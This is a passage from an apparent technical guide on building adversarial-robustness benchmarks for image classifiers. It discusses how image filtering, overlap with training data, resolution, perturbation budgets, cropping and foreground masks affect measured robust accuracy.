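A detector may also be unable to recognise some classes. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) used a ready-made segmentation model from the PyTorch library, which labels every pixel with a class. The model recognises only the 20 object classes of an older dataset, PASCAL VOC, which include neither books nor umbrellas. Filtering MS-COCO-IC by whether this model finds the right class would delete both classes, and with them almost a fifth of the test set. In Segment-6, it would delete the toilets and clocks.

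Builders may also apply rules that involve no model, such as requiring an object to exceed some size, sit near the centre or be the only one in the picture. Each rule is reasonable for a classification benchmark, but it too tends to keep the easier pictures. A single-object rule also discards the clutter that makes COCO distinctive.

Such rules also change the class mix. Suppose a test set has 100 cows and 100 books, with robust accuracies of 50% and 20%, for an average of 35%. A minimum size removes 10 cows but 60 books, because books in photographs are often small. Even if object size doesn't affect accuracy within either class, robust accuracy rises to 41% on the remaining 130 images ((45 + 8)/130). A benchmark builder can show such shifts by publishing the number of images per class before and after each filter, and the accuracy on the discarded images.

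### Keeping only correctly classified images

Studies of attacks often start from images that the classifier already labels correctly, so that existing errors don't count as successful attacks. But this filter raises clean accuracy to 100% by construction, and robust accuracy rises with it. The classifier with 30.80% robust accuracy on MS-COCO-IC would score about 50% on the filtered images, assuming that the images it gets wrong without an attack are also wrong under attack. This higher figure is one minus the attack success rate, and a reader who mistakes it for ordinary robust accuracy will overrate the classifier.

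Testing each classifier only on the images it labels correctly also gives every classifier a different test set. A weak classifier's set contains only a few easy images, while a strong one's also includes many harder images. Builders can avoid this by keeping only the images that all the classifiers label correctly, but the resulting set may be small and unusually easy. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, applied this rule with seven ImageNet networks, from the early AlexNet to two recent vision transformers. Only 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images (38%) passed. A mistake by AlexNet alone was enough to exclude an image.

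The images that passed still varied widely in how hard they were to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues built attacks on each network and counted how often they also fooled the other six, which gives 42 pairs of networks. Averaged over three kinds of attack, the attacks succeeded on fewer than five pairs for 585 images and on more than 25 pairs for 1,743. Even without an attack, ordinary noise or a change of contrast changed at least one network's answer on 9,615 images, about half, though the noise limit of 38/255 was generous.

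They then drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random and repeated this 10,000 times. For the same pair of networks and the same attack, the highest and lowest success rates differed by up to 12.5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about this size. If half of the attacks succeed, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 samples lie nearly four standard errors on either side of the average, or about 12 points apart. Two researchers who each draw one sample would typically get success rates about two points apart. Random selection is much less of a concern for benchmark builders than selection by a rule.

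Ozbulak and colleagues also looked for a way to identify easily attacked images that takes little computation. For each clean image, they divided each network's second-highest class probability by its highest. This ratio had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers under PGD, so images whose top two probabilities are close tend to be easier to attack. Removing the images with the highest and lowest ratios reduced the largest gap between draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points. Part of that reduction may come from the smaller pool itself, because samples of 1,000 drawn from it overlap more and so differ less.

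### Images that resist attack

A builder could go further and keep only images that networks still classify correctly after an attack. Pestana, Liu and colleagues did this in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* to find out whether some images resist attack whatever the network. They searched Flickr for 1,000 photographs of each ImageNet class, about a million in all, and used only recent uploads to avoid pictures already in ImageNet. Three pretrained networks all classified 434,337 of them correctly. The researchers then attacked each of these images with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255. All three networks still classified 15,554 of the images, or 3.6%, correctly.

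High accuracy on these images from the networks that selected them would prove little, because surviving the attack was the condition for entry. The informative results come from MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, which had no part in the selection:

| Network | Ordinary images, ε = 0.01 | Resistant images, ε = 0.01 | Resistant images, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0% | 55.4% | 8.4% |
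| ShuffleNet | 0% | 41.3% | 5.8% |
| MnasNet | 0% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

These undefended networks still classified roughly half of the resistant images correctly at the smaller budget. Resistance therefore transfers to other architectures to a considerable extent, but little of it remains at a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255. The class mix could explain part of the effect, because 396 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have no image in the resistant set. All the networks had also trained on ImageNet, which may make the same pictures easy for all of them.

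Such images can make a weak defence look strong. Pestana and colleagues tested BaRT, which applies a random series of distortions to a picture before classifying it. With MobileNet and PGD at 0.01, BaRT reached 60.0% accuracy on the resistant images and 4.4% on ordinary ones. This was only 4.6 points better than no defence on the resistant images and 4.4 points better on the ordinary ones, so almost all of the 60% came from the choice of images. Pestana and colleagues write that some published defences have reported nearly 100% accuracy on hand-picked subsets.

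Resistant images are too rare to distort a random sample much. If 3.6% of a test set were resistant and MobileNet classified 55% of those images correctly, its robust accuracy would rise from zero to 2%. If half the set were resistant, its accuracy would rise to 28%.

Recognising resistant images without running an attack is harder. Pestana and colleagues compared the two highest logits of a ResNet-50 and found that many ordinary images had a wider gap than resistant ones, so they consider this measure unreliable. The correlation of 0.58 that Ozbulak and colleagues found is compatible with that, because it accounts for only about a third of the variation. A simple classifier that used only texture, measured by statistics of grey levels in neighbouring pixels, could tell resistant from ordinary images 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Images with little contrast between neighbouring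 pixels were more likely to be resistant. To be certain, a benchmark builder can run PGD at a small budget against a few undefended networks. If the networks' accuracy stays well above zero, the test set is unusually easy.

### Test images that the network trained on

Small subsets often don't contain enough images to train a good classifier from scratch. Tong and colleagues gave this as their reason for starting with a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced its last layer and trained the network further on Segment-6, STL-10 or their ten ImageNet classes. STL-10's labelled pictures come from ImageNet, so its test images may have been used in pretraining. The ImageNet subset's 100 test images were used in pretraining if they came from ImageNet's training folder, but not if they came from its validation images, which standard pretraining leaves out. CUB, a well-known bird dataset,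 may have the same problem. *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB* quotes a warning from CUB's publishers that its test images may overlap with ImageNet's training images.

Ramos and colleagues measured how such overlap affects clean accuracy by testing a network trained on 400 million web images on ImageNet's validation set. Of the 50,000 validation images, 2,281 had a near-identical copy in the training data. The network classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 54% of the rest. Pictures that circulate widely online may also be easier to classify, so memory may not explain the whole difference. The overlap changed overall accuracy by less than a percentage point because it involved so few images. In a subset taken from the pretraining data, the overlap could make up most of the test set.

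Overlap can also lower accuracy. Ramos and colleagues found that 789 of ImageNet's validation images also appear in its training set, 778 of them with a different label. A ResNet-50 classified only 30% of the 789 correctly, compared with 80% of the whole validation set, apparently because it had learned the training labels. Where a near-identical training image had the same label, accuracy was 96%. Merging classes can remove a label conflict. If the two labels are different dog breeds, for example, Restricted ImageNet puts them in the same class, and the overlap may then raise accuracy.

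How to check for overlap depends on the dataset. For an ImageNet subset, the file names are enough, because validation images are named differently from training images. STL-10 images come without file names, so a builder has to compare the images themselves. Ramos and colleagues did this with CLIP, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They counted two images as identical if the similarity of their lists was at least 0.98 (the maximum is 1) and as near-identical if it was at least 0.95. In a trial with known copies, both thresholds caught every unaltered copy and gave practically no false alarms. However, when copies had been altered by changes such as rotation, cropping or recolouring, the 0.98 threshold caught only 8% of them and the 0.95 threshold only 16%.

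STL-10's images are only 96×96 pixels, so a fixed similarity threshold could miss many matches with the larger ImageNet originals. CLIP was good at ranking the original first when a copy had only been cropped or resized, even if the similarity fell below the threshold. It is therefore safer to shrink the ImageNet pictures to the same size, find the few nearest to each STL-10 test image and look at them. The benchmark's builder can then delete the matches from the pretraining set and pretrain again, or delete them from the test set, which takes much less compute. Deleting test images is another filter, so the paper should also report accuracy on the deleted images.

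Detectors and segmentation models need the same check. A model trained on a photograph, with human-drawn outlines as labels, will probably produce a better mask for that photograph than for a new one. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, a 2026 paper, found that a segmentation model for geospatial images did much better on test images that duplicated its training images than on new ones. These masks would make any defence that relies on them look stronger than it is, and a filter based on the detector's success would discard fewer images than it would if the images were new to the detector.

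This mistake is easy to make with COCO because its releases split the same photographs differently. The 2017 training set includes the 2014 validation set, as Ramos and colleagues note, except for the 5,000 photographs that the 2017 release uses for validation. If the MS-COCO-IC test crops come from the 2014 validation set, a model trained on the 2017 training set, like the one from the PyTorch library, was trained on about seven in eight of the source photographs.

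A builder can check for overlap between test and training photographs by comparing their identification numbers, which COCO keeps the same from one release to the next. A builder who wants masks from a model trained on the 2017 set should take test crops only from the 5,000 validation photographs in that release. With the ten classes of MS-COCO-IC, this would leave roughly 6,300 crops. Ramos and colleagues found near-identical pictures elsewhere in COCO for 3% of the validation photographs, or about 150, few enough to inspect by hand.

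## Setting resolution, crop and perturbation budget

After choosing the images, the builder must decide their size, how tightly to crop them and how much the attacker may change them. These decisions depend on each other because the effect of a given ε can vary with image size. For example, Tong and colleagues adversarially trained networks against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5 on Segment-6, 1.0 on STL-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet-10, their ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ε for ImageNet-10 is four times the ε for Segment-6, but it allows the smallest change per pixel value of the three.

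### Converting ℓ2 budgets

Let d be the number of values in an image (three per pixel) and δᵢ the change to value i. The root-mean-square (RMS) change is the square root of the average squared change:

r = √[(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)/d] = ‖δ‖₂/√d.

The attacker has to keep ‖δ‖₂ at or below ε, so r can be at most ε/√d. Multiplying by 255 converts this limit to levels on the 0–255 scale. A Segment-6 image has d = 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.5 the limit is 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.0090, or about 2.3 levels.

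| Dataset | Image size | Values (d) | ℓ2 budget | RMS change in levels | ℓ2 budget that would give 2.3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-6 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| STL-10 | 96×96 | 27,648 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-10 | 224×224 | 150,528 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

The square root of d is proportional to the side length, so an ℓ2 budget must grow in proportion to the side length to allow the same change per value. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives a general rule, ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p), which for p = 2 is the conversion above. The paper shows that this rule also keeps the average ratio of the image's norm, ‖x‖₂, to the size of the perturbation constant.

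If an ℓ2 attacker concentrates the change and moves each altered value by 8 levels, a budget of 0.5 covers 254 values, or a patch of about 9×9 pixels, which is 8% of a Segment-6 image. A budget of 2.0 covers 4,064 values, or about 37×37 pixels, but that is only 2.7% of an ImageNet-10 image. The Segment-6 attacker therefore has the largest budget relative to image size, whether the change is concentrated or spread out.

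### What an ℓ∞ budget fixes

An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each value may change, but not how many values change. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 image, so an attacker can change more values and draw finer patterns. Tong and colleagues used 8/255 on Segment-6 and 4/255 on the other two datasets. The largest permitted ℓ2 change is about 1.7 on Segment-6 and 6.1 on ImageNet-10, even though the limit per value on ImageNet-10 is half as large.

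The choice between a perturbation budget of 4/255 and one of 8/255 has a large effect on the score. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained a large network on ImageNet at 4/255. Its accuracy was 75.9% on clean images, 56.1% under attack at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Further training at 8/255 raised accuracy at that budget only to 33.2% and lowered clean accuracy to 71.7%. Anyone who builds a subset from ImageNet but uses the 8/255 budget customary for CIFAR-10 should therefore expect a much lower score than at ImageNet's customary 4/255.

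### Do larger images make attacks easier?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that ordinary networks become more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as the number of input values, d, grows. The core of their argument can be shown with one artificial neuron, which multiplies each input value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which changes the output by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Before training, researchers normally set the weights to random numbers of typical size 1/√d, so that the output has the same spread however many inputs there are. The sum then has d terms of about 1/√d each, so the output changes by about ε√d. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels makes this change seven times larger. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, and its effect would not grow with d.

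They prove that the same √d growth holds for many untrained multilayer networks, including convolutional ones. The proof does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, or any network after training. They therefore enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. Vulnerability still increased with image size, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training weakened this effect, and training strong enough to remove it also began to reduce clean accuracy. The test attack was very weak, limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one 8-bit level.

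The larger image alone cannot cause the effect. A classifier for 224×224 images could average each block of 7×7 pixels and pass the resulting 32×32 image to a smaller network. Changing each pixel value by at most ε changes each block average by at most ε, so this classifier is at least as robust under ℓ∞ as the smaller network is on 32×32 images. Averaging also divides the size of an ℓ2 perturbation by at least seven, so the budget of 2.0 on ImageNet-10 would shrink to 0.29 or less, compared with 0.5 on Segment-6. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise attribute the effect to the networks rather than the images. In their tests on 12 merged ImageNet classes, adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on 256×256 images than on shrunken copies, so the networks benefited from the extra detail.

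Other theorists attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They assume that the images of a class are spread widely through the space of possible images, which would put nearly all of them close to a boundary with another class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked this assumption and found that the share of the space filled by real classes shrinks very quickly as resolution rises. When they put their measurements into one such theorem, its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example fell below zero, so the bound is uninformative for these images.

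Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution increased in their experiments. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, on copies of three datasets (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures) resized to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They then measured the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For the most robust networks, the required change was about 6 to more than 20 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64.

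These factors are smaller without the squaring. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the food pictures, the RMS change needed fell from 4.5 levels at 64 pixels to 1.9 at 400, a factor of 2.4, whereas the factor would be 6.25 if the √d rule held exactly. For an undefended MobileNet, it fell from 0.90 to 0.17 levels, a factor of 5.3, which is closer to the rule. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training weakens the effect.

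The choice of unit can reverse the conclusion about whether higher resolution makes a network harder to attack. The attack on the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 needed a total ℓ2 distance of about 2.0 at 64 pixels and 5.2 at 400, which suggests that the network was harder to attack at the higher resolution. But each pixel value had to change by less than half as much at 400 pixels, which suggests that it was easier.

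Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Either way, shrinking the images isn't a reliable remedy. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness generally fell as images grew, but also worsened for very small images under all but one of the attacks.

### Attacking before or after resizing

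Most pipelines resize an image before passing it to the network, so the attacker can perturb either the original image or the resized one. These are different threat models even if ε is the same.

Enlarging 32×32 images to 224×224 to suit a network pretrained on ImageNet adds values but no detail. An attacker who perturbs an image before enlargement controls 3,072 values, and simple copying turns each into a block of 49 equal values. An attacker who perturbs it afterwards controls 150,528 values and can change the 49 copies independently, creating patterns that no enlarged 32×32 image could contain. The first attacker is restricted to a subspace with 2% of the dimensions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies this kind of restriction and treats vulnerability as a function of the share of dimensions available to the attacker.

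If enlargement copies pixels, an ℓ∞ attacker who acts afterwards can reproduce the effect of any attack made beforehand, because copying a change does not make it larger. True robust accuracy is therefore equal or lower when the attack comes after enlargement. The same is true of bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. Bicubic interpolation uses some negative weights, so it can push a change slightly beyond ε.

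An ℓ2 budget also needs converting. Copying each value 49 times multiplies the ℓ2 size of a perturbation by seven, so a budget of 0.5 before enlargement becomes 3.5 afterwards. If a researcher enlarges the images first and still allows only 0.5, the RMS limit drops from 2.3 levels to 0.33. The attacker can then change more values, but each by much less on average, so the measured robust accuracy may be far too high.

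If the pipeline shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of 2×2 pixels, an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 on the original leaves at most 1.0 on the smaller picture, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all four pixels in a block equally and lose nothing. A later crop removes any change outside the cropped area. An attacker who has to save the altered picture as an ordinary image file can also use only whole levels. This restricts the attack when the RMS limit is 1.3 levels, because rounding removes every change smaller than half a level.

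If the benchmark is meant to represent an attacker who uploads a picture, the attack should start from the original file and compute gradients through the resizing step. Attacking the resized image is simpler and common, but the paper should then give ε at that size. The attacker may still be able to change more values than the camera recorded. In MS-COCO-IC, for example, enlarging a 16×16 crop of a small object to 32×32 quadruples the number of values.

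Builders can adapt the network to small images instead of enlarging them. For Segment-6, Tong and colleagues replaced the 7×7 filters in the first layer of their ResNet-34 with 3×3 filters and reduced the stride from two pixels to one, so that the network could work with 32×32 images. Small images still rule out some other tools, such as the gaze-prediction model DeepGaze II, which needs images larger than 35×35.

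The software that prepares the images can also affect accuracy, even without an attack. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) tested adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with different resizing methods and decoders, the programs that turn a compressed file into pixels. Adversarial training made the networks less sensitive to the resizing method but not to the decoder. A benchmark builder can remove both sources of variation by publishing the processed images in a lossless format instead of a preprocessing script.

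### Testing a network at another resolution

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the test resolution. They trained their networks on 224×224 images, then resized the test images to between 192 and 384 pixels per side and attacked them at the new size. A larger image gives the ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, but it can also raise clean accuracy. The table shows both effects for the large network mentioned above, which they tested with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. The attack success rates are calculated from their accuracies.

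| Pixels per side | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy, 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| Attack success rate, 4/255 | 28.5% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| Robust accuracy, 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |
| Attack success rate, 8/255 | 60.2% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 61.6% | 63.9% |

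Increasing the resolution from 224 to 288 pixels raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by 1.1 points because the network classified more clean images correctly. The attack success rate, which is the share of those correct answers that the attack broke, rose only slightly. At 8/255, the stronger attack outweighed the gain in clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower at 320 pixels than at 224.

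In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, all eight networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points over 224 at a budget of 4/255. The best resolution for each network was chosen after comparing the results, which may slightly inflate the gains, but differences of this size still matter on a leaderboard. Croce and colleagues apply the same 4/255 budget to every ImageNet model in RobustBench, although the models take images of different sizes.

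These results are compatible with those of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Their measure counts only images that the network labels correctly before the attack, so it leaves out any gain in clean accuracy. They also trained a new network for each resolution and covered a much wider range of resolutions. Singh and colleagues found that the gain in ℓ2 robustness was marginal when they increased the ℓ2 budget in proportion to the side length, as the RMS conversion requires.

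### Cropping to the object

Cropping changes both what the picture shows and how many pixels the object occupies. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, tested the effect of cropping on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. He drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 photographs from the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, then ran ImageNet-trained networks on the full photographs and on the boxes alone. Clean accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes.

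The attack used ten photographs per category, 1,130 in all, with both versions resized to 224×224. The attack method was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every input value by ε in a single step in the direction that raises the loss.

| Network | Full image, 2/255 | Box, 2/255 | Full image, 8/255 | Box, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.53% | 3.27% | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| Inception-v3 | 3.18% | 9.03% | 1.42% | 4.87% |
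| ResNet-152 | 2.39% | 10.62% | 1.15% | 6.64% |

At 2/255, ResNet-152 correctly labelled 27 of the 1,130 full photographs and 120 of the boxes. Borji suggests that full photographs give the attacker more opportunities because they contain many pixels that contribute little to the network's decision. This may be part of the explanation, but the network also labelled many more boxes than full photographs correctly before the attack.

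Suppose clean accuracy was 25% on the full photographs and 50% on the boxes. The share of correct answers that survived the attack would then have risen from 9.6% to 21.2%. If that share had stayed at 9.6%, robust accuracy on the boxes would have been 4.8%, so higher clean accuracy would account for 2.4 of the 8.2 points gained. Borji reports the clean gain for the larger set, but how much of the robust gain it explains depends on clean accuracy on the 1,130 attacked photographs. A clean gain of 20 to 30 points could explain the whole difference only if clean accuracy on the full photographs were about 6% to 9%. It was probably higher, so the attack probably succeeded less often on the boxes.

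Even a lower attack success rate would not show that removing the background made the network more robust. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, so the boxes look more like the training images than the full scenes do. Borji raises this objection and later trained separate networks on full images and on boxes from COCO to address it. When a network is more confident about a familiar view, changing its answer usually takes a larger perturbation. Cropping also enlarges the object. If a box takes up a ninth of a photograph, the object gets nine times as many pixels after resizing, which gives the network more pixels to classify from and the attacker more to alter.

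The attack was also weak. At a similar budget, PGD reduced the accuracy of Pestana and colleagues' undefended networks on ordinary images to zero. Much of the 10.62% might therefore disappear under PGD, along with most of the difference between full photographs and boxes.

A cleaner comparison would use only photographs that the network labels correctly in both versions, and attack both with PGD. A third test could use the full photograph but let the attacker change only the pixels inside the box. If robust accuracy rose almost as much as it does with cropping, then cropping would help mainly by taking background pixels away from the attacker. If it hardly rose, the larger object or the closer match to the training images would be a more likely cause.

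## Producing foreground masks and filling the background

Even a tight crop contains some background, and separating it from the object requires a foreground mask. An oracle mask comes from human annotation or from the unattacked image, neither of which a deployed system would have. A model computes a predicted mask from the image it receives, attacked or not. Both kinds of mask contain errors, and what replaces the background also affects accuracy.

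### Outlines drawn by people

COCO's outlines are polygons around the visible part of each object. They fit cars and cows well but often enclose small gaps, such as those between the slats of a chair, so the mask includes some background.

ImageNet-S, a later addition to ImageNet, provides masks for part of the validation set. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut 12,321 objects from 918 classes out of these images, but warn that the cut-outs are not always coherent. At about 13 objects per class, a ten-class ImageNet subset would have only about 130 such test images, each accounting for almost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

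*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides object masks for about 19,000 training images and 750 test images from 15 ImageNet classes, which is enough to train a classifier on masked images. But Moayeri et al. chose classes whose surroundings strongly suggest the label, so removing the background will probably matter more on these classes than on ImageNet as a whole.

### Graph cuts

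Boxes take much less work to draw than outlines, and ImageNet has them for many of its images. GrabCut, an algorithm from 2004, turns a box into an outline:

1. Treat every pixel outside the box as background and, for now, every pixel inside it as foreground.
2. Work out which colours are typical of each group.
3. Relabel the pixels inside the box so that the total cost E is as low as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels settle.

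The cost in step 3 is

E = Σ Dᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ wᵢⱼ · [aᵢ ≠ aⱼ],

where aᵢ is the label of pixel i. The first sum runs over all pixels, and Dᵢ is high if the pixel's colour is unusual for its label. The second runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels. It adds a penalty wᵢⱼ when they have different labels, and the penalty is largest when their colours are alike. The outline therefore tends to follow sharp changes in colour. That works for a red car on a grey road but not for a green frog on a leaf.

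Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used GrabCut to build ImageNet-9, which merges 370 ImageNet classes into nine superclasses with 450 test images each. They kept only images with exactly one bounding box and dropped those on which GrabCut failed. They then checked the test masks by hand, but not the training masks, and deleted any that included a lot of background or missed the object altogether. These filters probably favour objects that stand out from their surroundings.

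A graph cut can also start without a box. Vaishnavi and colleagues did this for a second dataset, of German traffic signs, by assuming that pixels near the centre belong to the sign. The assumption suits road signs, which are usually central, regular in shape and strongly coloured. It would work less well for an off-centre object, such as a bird near the edge of a photograph. Even for the signs, the masks covered only about 25% of each image, which the researchers attribute to their improvised segmenter.

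### Detectors and segmentation models

Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2017, proposes boxes that may contain an object, gives each a class and a confidence score, and predicts a mask inside it. The usual version predicts the mask on a grid of 28×28 cells and stretches it to fit the box. On an object 140 pixels wide, each cell is five pixels wide, so antennae and bicycle spokes tend to disappear. The builder also has to choose a minimum confidence. Lowering it gives more images a mask, but more of the masks will be wrong.

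Meta's Segment Anything models, first released in 2023, outline whatever a user marks with a point or a box, without relying on a fixed list of classes. A point on a shirt could refer to the pocket, the shirt or the person wearing it, so the first model can return three masks with a quality estimate for each. The mask with the highest estimate may not cover the labeled object.

These models are designed for large photographs. The first Segment Anything model enlarges its input to 1,024 pixels on the longer side, which turns a 32×32 crop into a blur. With COCO, it is therefore better to segment the original photograph, then crop and shrink the photograph and mask together. STL-10 has no larger originals. Any model that makes masks is also open to adversarial attack.

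### Gaze prediction

To give each pixel a gaze value, DeepGaze II starts from the features of an object-recognition network and learns from recordings of where viewers' eyes came to rest. Tong and colleagues used it for STL-10 and ImageNet-10 because it is not limited to particular kinds of object. They set the threshold t halfway between the lowest and highest predicted values in each image:

t = 0.5 · (s_min + s_max).

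The threshold t is halfway between the lowest and highest values. Pixels above t are foreground and the rest are background. If the values run from 2 to 10, t is 6. If one small spot had a value of 30, t would rise to 16 and only that spot would remain in the foreground. The rule also labels some pixels as foreground in almost any picture, including one of an empty field.

The midpoint also depends on the scale. For values between 1 and 100, it is 50.5 on a linear scale and 10 on a logarithmic scale. Tong and colleagues describe the values as densities, but DeepGaze II's public code returns logarithms. They say that the foreground tends to be 50–60% of the image, which seems high for a threshold on densities, since predicted gaze is usually concentrated in small areas. Anyone who reuses the rule should state which scale it applies to.

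On either scale, the region above the threshold may not match the object. People look at faces and writing, so in a picture of a horse and rider the gaze may centre on the rider's head, which would leave the horse's legs in the background. Viewers also tend to look at the middle of a picture, whatever is there. Tong and colleagues distinguish predicted gaze, which forms scattered bubbles, from masks of salient objects, which are smooth and connected.

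Segment-6 uses COCO's object outlines instead, so "foreground" means the labelled object in Segment-6 and the places where people would probably look in the other two datasets. If a defence behaves differently on Segment-6 and STL-10, this difference in definition is one possible reason, as are the differences in image size and classes. Anyone building an ImageNet subset can check how well gaze masks match the objects by comparing the masks with the outlines in ImageNet-S.

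### One pixel too wide

The usual measure of mask quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks have in common divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose an object is a square with sides of s pixels, and the mask is one pixel too wide on every side. The mask then has sides of s + 2, and

IoU = s²/(s + 2)².

| Object | Image | Mask | IoU | Share of background let in |
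|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 32×32 | 22×22 | 0.83 | 13% |
| 140×140 | 224×224 | 142×142 | 0.97 | 2% |

Both objects fill 39% of their image, but a one-pixel error makes the mask include about seven times as large a share of the background in the smaller image. A mask at 32×32 could be off by only a seventh of a pixel and still reach an IoU of 0.97. A one-pixel error lowers IoU more for thin objects, to 0.65 for a strip of 4×100 pixels.

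Shrinking a photograph also blurs the object's boundary. In the 20×20 object, 76 of the 400 pixels (19%) lie on the edge, compared with 3% in the larger one. After shrinking, many of these edge pixels mix object and background, and no mask can separate the two. If the builder applies the mask before shrinking, the edge pixels mix the object with black, while shrinking first leaves some of the background in the picture, such as the grass around a cow. The shrunken mask also has fractional values along the edge, which the builder has to round, usually at one half.

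*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains a network to produce masks that hide much of each image, together with a ResNet-18 that classifies what remains. Clean accuracy on the masked images was 8.4 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-18's on CIFAR-100 (32×32 images) and 2.2 points lower on ImageNet (224×224). Lower resolution may explain some of the larger drop on CIFAR-100, but that dataset also has far fewer training images.

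### How much backgrounds reveal

Removing the background takes away information as well as pixels an attacker could change. Xiao and colleagues measured this loss of information by recombining objects and backgrounds from ImageNet-9. The table gives the clean accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks, each trained on a different version of the images. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

| Test images | Trained on originals | Trained on random backgrounds | Trained on black backgrounds |
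|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95% | 73.23% | 54.62% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.80% | 71.33% | 47.63% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.58% | 71.53% | 35.88% |
| Object on black | 63.23% | 74.89% | 84.20% |
| Background only | 40.54% | 14.62% | 22.59% |

The network trained on the original pictures correctly classified 40.54% of pictures with the object removed. A network trained on such background-only pictures reached 50.25%. Backgrounds also misled the first network, whose accuracy fell by 20 points when a background from the object's own class was replaced with one from a random class. The original pictures should not be the baseline for this comparison, because cutting out and pasting an object leaves rough edges, and even a background from the right class lowered accuracy by 12 points.

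Training on random backgrounds nearly removed this dependence. The network's accuracy stayed between 71% and 75% whenever the object was visible, but on the original images it was almost 13 percentage points less accurate than the first network. Adversarial training did not narrow the gap between own-class and random backgrounds, so a classifier that resists small changes to every pixel can still rely heavily on the background.

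Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This figure is a worst case over a very large number of combinations, with no limit on how much the background changes, so it is not comparable to an attack success rate at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Networks pretrained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds. Their accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the object's own class, and it was 12% to 21% on backgrounds alone. To make the background-only pictures, the researchers filled the object's box with copies of a strip from the rest of the scene. They avoided inpainting, in which a model generates a plausible background to replace the object, because such a model might learn to fill a hole in a picture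 of a flower with an insect.

Bersch and colleagues used inpainting, with a person choosing the area to fill and checking every result. Fully automatic inpainting had often left repeated textures or remnants of the object. On the resulting 1,137 scenes, six ImageNet classifiers predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. This result is hard to compare with the 12% to 21% on ImageNet-9, which has only nine classes and fills the hole differently. The inpainting model may also have added new clues to the missing object.

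They then pasted objects into 260 of these scenes to make 953,862 pictures, and tested 35 models of many designs. For each scene, they used ten trained classifiers to rank all other classes by their similarity to the class of the original object. Accuracy fell steadily as the pasted object became less similar to the original one, by 9 to 19 points over the whole range. The average fall was 14.5 points, of which 9.9 remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each scene and cut-out. Visible edges around the pasted objects explained almost none of the fall.

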